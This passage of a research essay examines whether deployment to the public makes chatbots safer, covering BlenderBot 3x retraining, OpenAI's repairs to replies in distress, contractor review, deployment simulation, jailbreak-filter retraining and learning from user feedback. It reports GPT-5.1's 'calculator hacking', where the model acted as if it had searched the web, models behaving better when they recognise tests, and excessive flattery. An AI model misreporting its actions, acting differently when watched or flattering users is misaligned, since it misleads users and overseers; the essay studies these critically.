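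- They added examples of when not to refuse. They paired harmless conversations with the refusal and marked these pairs as bad, so the Cringe loss made a refusal less likely there.

| Training of the small model | Safe replies, harmless conversations | Safe replies, most adversarial conversations | Reward score | Overlap with expert replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.2% | 64.2% | 83.3% | 16.5 |
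| Reward model's labels | 97.8% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| Adding unsafe replies as bad examples | 98.0% | 64.8% | 71.3% | 12.3 |
| Adding one fixed safe reply | 100% | 99.4% | 39.7% | 13.8 |
| Adding varied safe replies | 100% | 99.4% | 87.7% | 15.6 |
| Adding varied safe replies and examples of when not to refuse | 100% | 99.6% | 90.4% | 17.2 |

With both changes, the model kept almost all of its gain in quality and nearly always gave a reply that the classifier accepted. This is the strongest safety result in the study, and it depended on users leading the chatbot into situations where it failed and on researchers deciding what it should have said.

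Meta had already used this method to train BlenderBot 2 to give set replies on unsafe subjects, before any of these public conversations took place. For BlenderBot 3 it had chosen a separate safety classifier instead, because its tests suggested that this was safer and kept the chatbot just as engaging. To measure what the public added, the researchers would have had to train the same model on the same kind of safe replies in conversations written by crowdworkers. They did not report that comparison, so crowdworkers' conversations might have worked just as well as the public's or much worse.

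The score of over 99% also calls for some caution, because the updated classifier that scored the replies also picked out the unsafe replies for training. It was itself trained on labelled examples from the same public data. If it missed some kind of unsafe reply, such as polite but dangerous medical advice, the researchers would neither have corrected those replies nor counted them as failures. A template that offers to change the subject will also pass this kind of test almost every time. The score therefore shows that the model learned when to change the subject, by the classifier's standard. Nobody checked the replies by hand or tested whether changing the subject was the right response for the user.

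### The retrained safety filter

Public conversations also helped the researchers improve the classifier, which works as a filter around the chatbot. They trained a new version on the old safety datasets plus labelled examples from the BlenderBot 3 conversations, and compared it with the launch version. They again used F1 to score both versions. For a classifier, F1 combines the share of unsafe messages it catches with the share of flagged messages that are really unsafe. A perfect score is 100.

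| Test data | Launch filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 public conversations | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Crowdworkers provoking a chatbot | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Comments on Wikipedia | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Crowdworkers' ordinary messages | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Crowdworkers' messages written to fool a classifier | 86.2 | 78.7 |

The improvement on the public conversations is very large. A filter can do well on four older tests and still miss much of what goes wrong on a public website. Xu and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that public users differ greatly from crowdworkers, and that a filter needs training data from the setting where it will be used.

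However, the old filter's score of 51.4 makes the gap between crowdworkers and the public look larger than it is. The old filter was running during the public demonstration and had already blocked the replies it classified as unsafe, so the unsafe replies left in the data were the ones it had missed. A new filter trained on those misses was almost certain to score higher on similar replies. A fairer test would use fresh conversations from an unfiltered chatbot, with people labelling what both filters would have blocked.

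Performance was unaffected on three of the older datasets but fell by 7.5 points on the messages written to fool a classifier. The researchers nevertheless write that performance on the older datasets was unaffected. Crowdworkers had made these messages deliberately hard to detect, for example by being offensive without swearing. The retrained filter was apparently better at catching the failures that BlenderBot 3's users had run into and worse at catching some carefully disguised ones. A developer could probably avoid this loss by adjusting the mix of training data, but would have to keep the old tests to notice it.

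Even so, if talking with the public made BlenderBot 3 safer, it most likely did so through the filter. The conversations contained failures that Meta's earlier tests had missed, and the company could install a new filter without retraining the chatbot.

### The full-size model

To build BlenderBot 3x, the researchers returned to the model with 175 billion parameters. They started from BlenderBot 3's base model and original training tasks, then added the public conversations, using the Cringe loss. Both the reward model and the updated safety classifier labelled the replies. The researchers also dropped good examples from conversations with users who had sent unsafe messages.

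The researchers trained the model in three rounds. After each of the first two, the new model wrote replies, and the reward model labelled them for the next round. During the second round, the researchers noticed the reward model was missing some poor replies, so they added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation.

To compare the models, they took 213 public conversations that they had kept out of the reward model's training. Each model wrote replies, and crowdworkers judged them:

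| Model | Good replies | Inappropriate replies |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 1.3% |
| BlenderBot 3x, one round | 88.7% | 1.3% |
| BlenderBot 3x, two rounds | 90.9% | 0.6% |
| BlenderBot 3x, three rounds | 94.4% | 0.4% |

The rise in good replies is large, and people judged the replies directly, which is much better evidence of quality than the small model's reward score. Much as in the small model, the first round improved quality without changing the share of inappropriate replies. That share fell only in the later rounds.

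The safety figures are small, though. Xu and colleagues give the number of conversations but not the number of replies. If the crowdworkers judged about 500 replies per model, the fall from 1.3% to 0.4% would mean a drop from six or seven inappropriate replies to two.

More seriously, the researchers chose only conversations in which everything so far was safe. They claim in their summary that BlenderBot 3x gives "safer responses in challenging situations", but this comparison left those situations out. The appendix has statistics for other thresholds of adversarial conversation and the comparison of paid and unpaid labels, but no further safety test of the full-size model. The evidence from challenging situations comes from the small model, whose safety improved only after the researchers added examples of safe replies. They don't mention using those examples to train the full-size model.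 These results therefore don't show that BlenderBot 3x was 99% safe with hostile users.

### What organic users made of the new version

The researchers also put BlenderBot 3x on the public website and compared users' reactions to the old and new models over 957 conversations. Visitors could write whatever they liked, so this test could include hostile conversations. Users liked 3.47% of the new model's replies and flagged 0.07% as inappropriate, compared with 2.12% and 0.15% for the old model. Both models ran with the retrained filter, so the filter does not explain the difference.

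But these percentages are based on very few flags. If the conversations were of the usual length and evenly divided between the models, users flagged about nine replies by the old model and four by the new one. Crowdworkers had already disagreed with almost half of such flags. Unless the website assigned visitors to the models at random, a few more trolls in one group could also explain the difference.

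The crowdworkers' comparison was the main check on the full-size model before BlenderBot 3x went online. Meta had promised at launch to study how retraining affected safety before releasing a new version. If the comparison was the whole study, it left out the conversations in which failures were most likely.

### How much credit belongs to the conversations?

Two other models in the same test make the safety result harder to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama, a newer base model from Meta, on BlenderBot 3's original tasks without any of the public conversations. Crowdworkers found 0.6% of the smaller version's replies and 0.9% of the larger one's inappropriate, compared with 1.3% of BlenderBot 3's, but they rated far fewer of the Llama replies as good (72.3% and 75.8%). Changing the base model had roughly the same effect on inappropriate replies as two rounds of training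 on public conversations. These percentages are so small that their order might easily change in another sample, but a chatbot can clearly do better on safety while doing worse on quality.

The comparison between BlenderBot 3 and 3x is fairer, since both started from the same base model. But BlenderBot 3x benefited from the public conversations, the crowdworkers' labels, older safety datasets, the Cringe loss and the extra rules together. Adding the conversations without labels to the small model's training either lowered the reward score or raised it by less than a point, which suggests that the conversations alone would have achieved little.

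Meta also originally claimed that the more people interact with the chatbot, the safer it becomes, but the researchers did not vary the number of public conversations. The chatbot improved between rounds of training because they went over the same collection again with new replies from the model and better labels. To test the claim, they could have trained one copy of the model on 20,000 conversations and another on 200,000, with the same labels and methods, then compared them on hostile conversations that neither had seen. Meta has since released more than 353,000 of the conversations to researchers, and *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used BlenderBot data to study how to judge the quality of a reply from users' behaviour.

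## Using public conversations to find and repair failures

Meta's retraining of the BlenderBot 3 filter is a small example of the idea behind iterative deployment, which is that the public runs into failures the developer's tests missed and staff repair them. This idea is the strongest form of the claim that talking with the public makes a chatbot safer.

In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. In one of her examples, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all their data. A tester who only read the code might have approved it.

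### How many conversations it takes to meet a rare failure

Suppose a chatbot fails dangerously in one conversation in a million. If p is the chance of failure in one conversation, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rare failure, this chance is very close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures.

| Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
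|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | more than 99.99% |

A developer that runs 10,000 test chats therefore has a 99% chance of missing this failure. Ten million public conversations will almost certainly produce it, but about ten people will have encountered it by then.

Someone also has to notice the failure and report it. BlenderBot 3's users reported, at best, about one in twenty of the replies that were inappropriate by crowdworkers' standards. Ten million conversations would produce ten of our rare failures, but at that reporting rate there is only a 39% chance that anyone would report one. To be 95% sure of at least one report, the developer would need 60 million conversations, in which about sixty people would encounter the failure.

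ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media (Cox, 2026). If each of them had one conversation a week, a failure that occurs in one in a million conversations would happen about 900 times a week. The developer would probably hear of it within days, and the amount of harm would depend mostly on how long the repair took.

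This arithmetic slightly overstates the public's advantage, because good testers look for likely failures rather than chatting at random. If they suspect a particular subject, and the chatbot fails in one of every thousand conversations about it, 10,000 test chats on that subject would find about ten failures without the public's help. The public's advantage is greatest for failures that nobody suspected, like the Excel macro, and much smaller for well-known dangers, such as requests for help with weapons.

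### Failures that nobody reports

Critics of learning from deployment can point out that many harms go unreported. Someone who gets a confident but wrong answer about a medicine may never find out, and someone who feels worse after a conversation may just close the window.

Sheahan's method is a partial answer. She had language models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, and then work out whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong. She used only conversations from users whose settings allowed it. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. In some of them, the user didn't seem to have noticed the problem. Newer models' verdicts also matched human experts' labels more closely than older models' did.

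Although violations are twice as likely in conversations where the user's mood worsens, the method may still miss most violations. If moods worsen in only a small share of conversations, most violations will be in the rest. The method also misses flattery that users enjoy, because it relies on them being unhappy.

The person harmed may not be in the conversation. ChatGPT helped one user polish a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found this conversation only because the user's own messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

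### One repair, from the logs to a new version

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one repair, to ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. On 2 September 2025, it previewed its plans for the next 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. The plans included sending sensitive conversations to a different kind of model. After retraining GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, OpenAI reported results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*.

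Staff first wrote detailed guides to three kinds of problem: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Each guide described the warning signs and what good and bad replies looked like, and outside experts reviewed the definitions. Staff then used the guides to estimate how often these problems came up in real conversations.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
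|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.)

Out of every million weekly users, about 700 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1,500 showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Testers could have guessed that such conversations happen, but OpenAI needed the logs to learn how common they were.

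The estimates are rough, as OpenAI acknowledges, because even a good detector raises many false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If 100 in a million messages showed such signs, it would find 90 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, so somebody would still have to sort them.

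More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the repair. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, and others rated replies or advised on the guides. OpenAI then trained the model further, expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. Finally, it measured the replies again in three ways:

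| Area | Fall in bad replies in real use, OpenAI's estimate | Acceptable replies in OpenAI's automated test, earlier and new GPT-5 | Fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

OpenAI's headline claim, that bad replies fell by 65% to 80%, is its own estimate, made using its own guides. It didn't publish the underlying rates. A 65% fall could mean going from 10% bad replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and these would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

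The clinicians' judgement is better evidence, although OpenAI recruited them from the same network that had helped with the repair. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found a smaller improvement, but they were comparing the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, so the columns don't measure the same change. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses, so some repairs that one clinician considers improvements will look like mistakes to another.

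All three measures improved, so ChatGPT probably became safer for people in distress. It is harder to say how much of this was due to the public. OpenAI learned from the conversations how often the problems occurred and drew realistic cases from them, but much of the knowledge of what to say came from the clinicians. OpenAI didn't report training a second copy of the model on clinicians' invented scenarios alone, which might have worked nearly as well.

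A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), suggests that the first repair left gaps. The company worked on dangers that become clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones. It trained ChatGPT to pay more attention to earlier warning signs and gave it short "safety summaries" of relevant past conversations. In tests of long conversations, safe performance rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for threats to others. Across separate conversations, it rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others.

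In October 2025, OpenAI had already claimed more than 95% reliability in difficult long conversations. A 50% rise from that level is impossible, so the 2026 tests must have included cases that ChatGPT handled much worse. The new figures come from internal tests that simulate high-risk situations, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure for real use.

### The people who read the conversations

Repairs like this depend on a lot of human labour, and clinicians do only a small part of it. Cox reported in September 2026, using leaked documents and real prompts, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for Project Lily to read users' ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review to improve its models. Meta also uses contractors to improve its training data and told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information they see.

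A Project Lily contractor reads a user's message, summarises what the user wanted, and rates four possible replies from 1 to 7, according to Tom's Guide's *Humans may be reading your ChatGPT prompts*. The instructions tell contractors to mark down replies for needless emojis, cluttered formatting, excessive flattery, support for irrational thoughts, and claims to human experience such as "As a chef, I like to...".

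Part of this work relates to safety, because flattery can harm a vulnerable user, but much of it concerns style. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that the contractors flag only obvious factual mistakes and that OpenAI checks for dangerous conversations separately. The contractors reportedly earn more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Contradictory guidelines would produce contradictory ratings, which would give the model an unclear training signal.

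Users lose some privacy in this process. Contractors don't see usernames, and a program first removes names, addresses and similar details, but OpenAI admits that the program misses some. Contractors often also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which may reveal their job or general location. Some users had asked ChatGPT to "keep this between us", according to Tom's Guide.

According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, OpenAI didn't answer directly when 404 Media asked whether the company had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts. After publication, OpenAI pointed to a page on its website that mentions human review to "improve model performance". Personal accounts allow training on conversations by default, and opting out doesn't withdraw those already in the system.

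Poor privacy could also make the repairs less effective. People whose conversations are most useful for improving replies to distress may have the strongest reasons to opt out once they learn that a stranger might read what they wrote. The developer would then have less information about the conversations in which its mistakes do the most harm.

### Testing the next model on old conversations

Perhaps the most serious objection to iterative deployment is that users suffer the failures the developer learns from. They wanted help with a spreadsheet or support during a bad week, and few would think of themselves as test subjects. Cox mentions lawsuits against OpenAI which allege that GPT-4o's excessive agreeableness contributed to several suicides.

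Developers can reduce this drawback by reusing old conversations, because the new model's mistakes in these tests never reach a user. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with its current model, removes identifying details, deletes the model's last reply, and has an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then counts various kinds of bad reply. OpenAI uses the counts to forecast how often each kind will occur after release, and can later check the forecast against real use.

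*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The one important new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during that period was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation would have exposed this before release. That is encouraging, although the researchers ran the test afterwards and the fault was fairly common.

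Models can often recognise a test and may behave better when they do. Real conversations also solve this problem, which more in-house testing might not. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

The forecasts were useful, but their accuracy varied. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change, although the researchers had predicted that it would be. In the worst case, they forecast 1.7 instances of calculator hacking per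 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute such errors mostly to differences between the simulation and the live service, and say they have since fixed what they think was the main one.

The method leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who doesn't allow OpenAI to use their data. It also cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so our one-in-a-million failure would still reach the public first. Forecasts make a model safer only if OpenAI acts on them. OpenAI says the results have already informed its repairs and release decisions, but it hasn't published how much safer they made the released models.

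Outsiders can check only some of this, because developers keep their conversations private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, published with users' consent. The forecasts were typically within a factor of about three of the true rates, but the errors were about 37 times as large for failures involving tool use and longer tasks as for other failures. As people use chatbots for more of this work, old public conversations will probably become less useful for checking developers' claims.

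### Retraining filters on a few new attacks

A safety classifier is much quicker to repair than the chatbot it protects. This matters most for jailbreaks, which are messages users write to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

Repairing a failure may take only a few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each of several kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write up to 1,000 similar messages per kind, and retrained a filter on them. The success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions that the filter hadn't seen, it fell by a factor of more than 15. The filter blocked hardly any more harmless messages than before.

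Attacks on the retrained filter succeeded 12% of the time on average without the machine-written examples, and about 1.3% with them. More real examples also helped, but most of the benefit came from the first one. This weakens the claim that more conversation means more safety, because once the public has shown the developer a new kind of attack, thousands of repetitions may add little.

Peng and colleagues ran their tests in a laboratory, and the altered attacks were variations on kinds that the filter had learned about. *Rapid Response* therefore offers little evidence about entirely new kinds of attack. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a similarly rapid gain for another defence, whose detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 hostile messages.

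*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for updating a commercial filter in daily use at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that employs some of the researchers. When the filter misses something, the system writes about 4,000 training examples from at least 30 real or illustrative ones, retrains the filter and tests it. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

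These are the company's own figures, and the filter succeeded against threats it had been retrained for. Besides the warnings from users, Sangfor's staff collected new attacks from their own tests, research papers and security forums. A developer that never spoke to the public could still have used those sources.

Retraining a filter on a new threat can also make it worse at catching old ones, according to *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), which proposes adding a specialist filter for each new threat instead. BlenderBot 3's filter got worse at catching carefully disguised messages after it was retrained. Ming and colleagues say that their filter kept its general ability through six rounds of retraining, so the loss is avoidable.

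### Failures that are too costly to learn from

Learning from failures works best when each failure does little damage. If twenty people see a rude reply before somebody reports it, most users would probably tolerate that for the sake of a better chatbot. It would be absurd to tolerate twenty working sets of instructions for a biological weapon for the same reason. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own method, since a quick repair may not be enough when a single reply could cause great harm.

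For some systems, OpenAI now looks for failures before the public gets access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that can work by itself for long periods. OpenAI gave people inside the company limited access and monitored the model's use. The model failed in ways the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards from those failures, and restored limited access.

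OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment, arguing that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The case is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss. But the users worked for OpenAI, so it also shows that a developer can learn from real use without exposing the public to the risk.

A few thousand employees testing a chatbot internally use it in less varied ways than hundreds of millions of strangers would, so they are unlikely to run into a one-in-a-million failure. They are even less likely to bring it the problems of a lonely teenager or someone in a manic episode. A developer can widen access in stages, from staff to a small outside group and then to everyone, and stop when it finds something serious. This exposes fewer people to failures, but a very rare and catastrophic one could still go unnoticed at every stage. To guard against such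 failures, the developer has to rely on experts who deliberately search for them and on safeguards that work the first time, or else keep the model from the public.

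## How well users' ratings and reactions measure good behaviour

When staff fix a fault that the public has run into, they decide what the chatbot should have said. A developer can also leave that decision to users by training the chatbot on their reactions, which is much cheaper but only as reliable as those reactions.

A single rating is hard to interpret. Someone who gives a thumbs-down to an answer about tax may have spotted a mistake, disliked the tone or wanted something shorter. Users who don't rate an answer may be satisfied or may have given up.

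### Who rates, and what a rating leaves out

Most users never rate anything, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. BlenderBot 3's visitors rated fewer than one reply in twenty. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) says that users leave feedback far more often because something went wrong than because a reply delighted them. The paper cites a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of its replies were good, when the true figure was 83%.

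A few angry users can make the share of positive ratings much lower than the share of good replies. Suppose 8,300 of 10,000 replies are good, and users rate 1% of the good replies and 9.5% of the bad ones. The developer receives 83 ratings of good replies and about 162 of bad ones, so only 34% of the ratings are positive.

The paper's correction builds on a standard survey method. The developer sorts conversations into groups, estimates the quality of each group from its ratings, and weights each group by its share of all conversations. If cooking makes up half of all conversations but a tenth of the ratings, it still counts for half of the result. This weighting helps when some subjects attract more ratings than others, but on its own it doesn't help if unhappy users rate cooking conversations more often than happy users do.

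Button presses also carry little information. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took good answers to difficult questions, had a model insert an error in each, and asked other models to improve the answers. The smaller of their two main models fixed 49% of the errors with no hint, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. A thumbs-down corresponds to the weakest hint. The hints came from a model that knew where the error was, and real users are often less sure where it is.

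### Learning from what users write next

Researchers have therefore tried to learn from users' ordinary messages. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, a "self-feeding chatbot". After each message from the other person, a second component used the conversation to estimate how satisfied that person was. A message such as "What are you talking about?" is a fairly clear sign of dissatisfaction. If the estimate was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system saved the person's message as an example to imitate. Otherwise, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said, and the system saved the answer.

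The researchers collected 60,000 examples of each kind and retrained the chatbot on them, together with about 131,000 examples from conversations between people. Each new kind made it better at picking a suitable reply, and using both worked best. But the "users" were crowdworkers making small talk, and the researchers tested conversation rather than safety.

People's answers to the chatbot's question were also not always usable as replies. In a sample of 200, 53% could have been the chatbot's reply word for word. Others were instructions, such as "answer the question about having children!" A year later, *Learning Improvised Chatbots from Adversarial Modifications of Natural Language Feedback* (2020) reported that training directly on such answers did not help a chatbot that was already strong, but that turning each answer into a plausible reply before training did.

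Modern language models are much better at this kind of rewriting. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used it in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. They had a model sort users' messages from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% repeated a request with some feedback, such as "i said 2000 + word" after an essay that was too short. The second category is broad, and also includes a message asking for 20 more ideas and for them to be creative, which isn't necessarily a complaint about the first 20.

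The main version of the method works as follows:

1. A language model reads a user's past messages and writes up to five points about how that person likes the chatbot to reply. The researchers call this summary a persona.
2. The model being trained rewrites the reply that came before the user's feedback, taking the feedback into account.
3. An existing reward model scores the rewrite and the original with the persona in view. The researchers discard rewrites that score lower than the original, and then filter the remaining pairs for quality.
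4. Training makes the model more likely to write the rewrite and less likely to write the original.

For the last step, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. For each pair, it tries to increase

log(P(rewrite) / P₀(rewrite)) − log(P(original) / P₀(original)),

where P is the probability that the model now gives a reply and P₀ is the probability before training. At the start, both fractions are 1 and the result is 0. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the result rises to log 4, or about 1.39.

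A second version covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 replies, the reward model scores them using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a training pair. This version doesn't use the user's reaction to any particular reply.

Jin and colleagues kept only English conversations of at most ten turns, from users with between three and 100 conversations and some meaningful feedback. They also replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B, the small Meta model they were training. The model therefore rewrote replies that the users had never seen, and some of the users' complaints may not have applied to the new replies.

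The researchers trained comparison models on similar requests without users' feedback or personas, which makes it possible to see what the users' reactions added:

| Training | Replies preferred to ChatGPT's originals, by a simulated user | Win rate on a standard test of following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites made with feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
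| Reward model without personas | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Training on rewrites raised the first score by 19.5 points, but 13.8 of those points came without any feedback. On the standard test, feedback and personas each added less than a point. Users' reactions mainly helped the model suit particular people. Ten human judges preferred the two trained models to the untrained one in 73% and 74% of comparisons, but they did not judge the versions without feedback.

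The data needed heavy filtering. Training on rewrites raised the score from the simulated user by 23.4 points with the quality filters, but by only 2.5 without them. More varied users also helped: conversations from 1,268 people produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten. This supports the developers' claim that talking with more people makes a chatbot better, but only as it applies to quality.

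None of the tests measured safety. The only safeguard the researchers describe in the rewriting is a sentence instructing the model to follow safety guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise", so they evidently expected some users to ask for unsafe changes. If the rewrites were safe, that was partly because the researchers had told the model to overrule those users.

### When feedback from real conversations helps

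Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that feedback can make a model worse. They selected conversations in which users had reacted negatively from WildChat and LMSYS (a collection from a website where people compare chatbots), and had GPT-4o-mini write better replies. It wrote one set from the user's request alone and another from both the request and the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations at a time.

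The WildChat results show the problem. The first two columns are scores out of 10 on 80 short, two-part questions. The last two are scores on longer, harder requests, where a bad model can score below zero.

| Replies used for training | Vicuna, short questions | Mistral, short questions | Vicuna, hard requests | Mistral, hard requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
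| New replies in random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training with the complaints gave the best scores on short questions but the worst scores of the three kinds of training on hard requests. Vicuna did worse on the hard requests after this training than with no extra training. Liu and colleagues suggest that these requests already stated clearly what the user wanted, so a model that had learned to guess at unspoken wishes may have followed the requests less closely.

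Simply encouraging replies that users praised and discouraging those they criticised gave mixed results too. Praise was a particularly bad guide to safety. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read examples, they found users praising the chatbot for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safeguards and praised it as encouragement. Training on all positive reactions would therefore reward some of the replies that developers most want to prevent.

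There is some disagreement about whether the method or the feedback was at fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is useful but that automatic judges miss its benefits. They had a larger and a smaller model revise 1,000 replies that real users had criticised. The larger model resolved 89% of the complaints when it saw the user's feedback and 70% when it didn't, while the smaller model resolved 53% and 26%. Another language model then judged the revisions. When only the revision written with feedback had resolved the complaint, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time if the larger model had written it and 54% if the smaller one had. The judge seemed to favour improvements in style over corrections of substance.

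This is a fair warning about automatic judges, which Liu and colleagues also used, but it doesn't settle the matter. A reply written to answer a complaint will do well on a test of whether it answered the complaint. A language model also did the judging, and on the real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers revised individual replies but did not train a model on them, so they cannot rule out the harm that Liu and colleagues found.

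Both studies had to deal with feedback that applies to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the next person who asks for pasta may want bacon. A model judged that 47.9% of the real complaints should affect replies to everybody.

*WildReward* (2026) had a more encouraging result. It trained reward models directly on people's reactions in real conversations. These models did as well as conventional ones or better, including some about ten times as large. They did particularly well at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, which the paper attributes to people often objecting to long answers that are wrong. This explanation is plausible for mistakes users can recognise, such as code that doesn't run.

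### Thanks for a failure

The studies of real conversations train a model once or a few times. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated what happens when a model learns from reactions every night, with nobody checking the results. He did 127 runs of up to a year, using small models that could fit on a phone.

In most of the runs, the model worked as a shopping assistant in a simulated online shop. Each day it attempted 30 requests, and a simulated shopper reacted to each attempt. Some kind of judge then chose which attempts had gone well enough to learn from, and the model trained on those overnight. Kongsilp regularly tested the model on 50 other requests and scored it out of 100.

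The choice of judge made a large difference after two weeks:

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true result | 63 |
| The shopper's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own opinion | 27 |
| The model's own opinion, with the shopper's words | 23 |
| No learning | 14 |

The models that judged themselves learned quickly and then got worse. After a week, those that didn't read the shopper's words averaged 55 and those that did averaged 45. Kongsilp ran five of the latter for a year. They peaked at about 52 on day 6 and ended at 5, well below their starting level. A model that learned from the true result stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week onwards.

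Kongsilp then had a separate model do the judging from the shopper's reaction, without seeing the purchase. This model did not learn during the run, so it could not drift. The first version coped fairly well with shoppers who reacted plainly. For the second, he made the shoppers behave more like people, so that some gave up politely or moved on without comment. Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night and never recovered.

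One shopper asked for loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the assistant bought nothing. The shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this conversation the top score, so the assistant trained on its own failure. In each of the three runs, one to three such examples were enough to leave the assistant hardly ever completing a purchase, because it had few other examples to train on that night.

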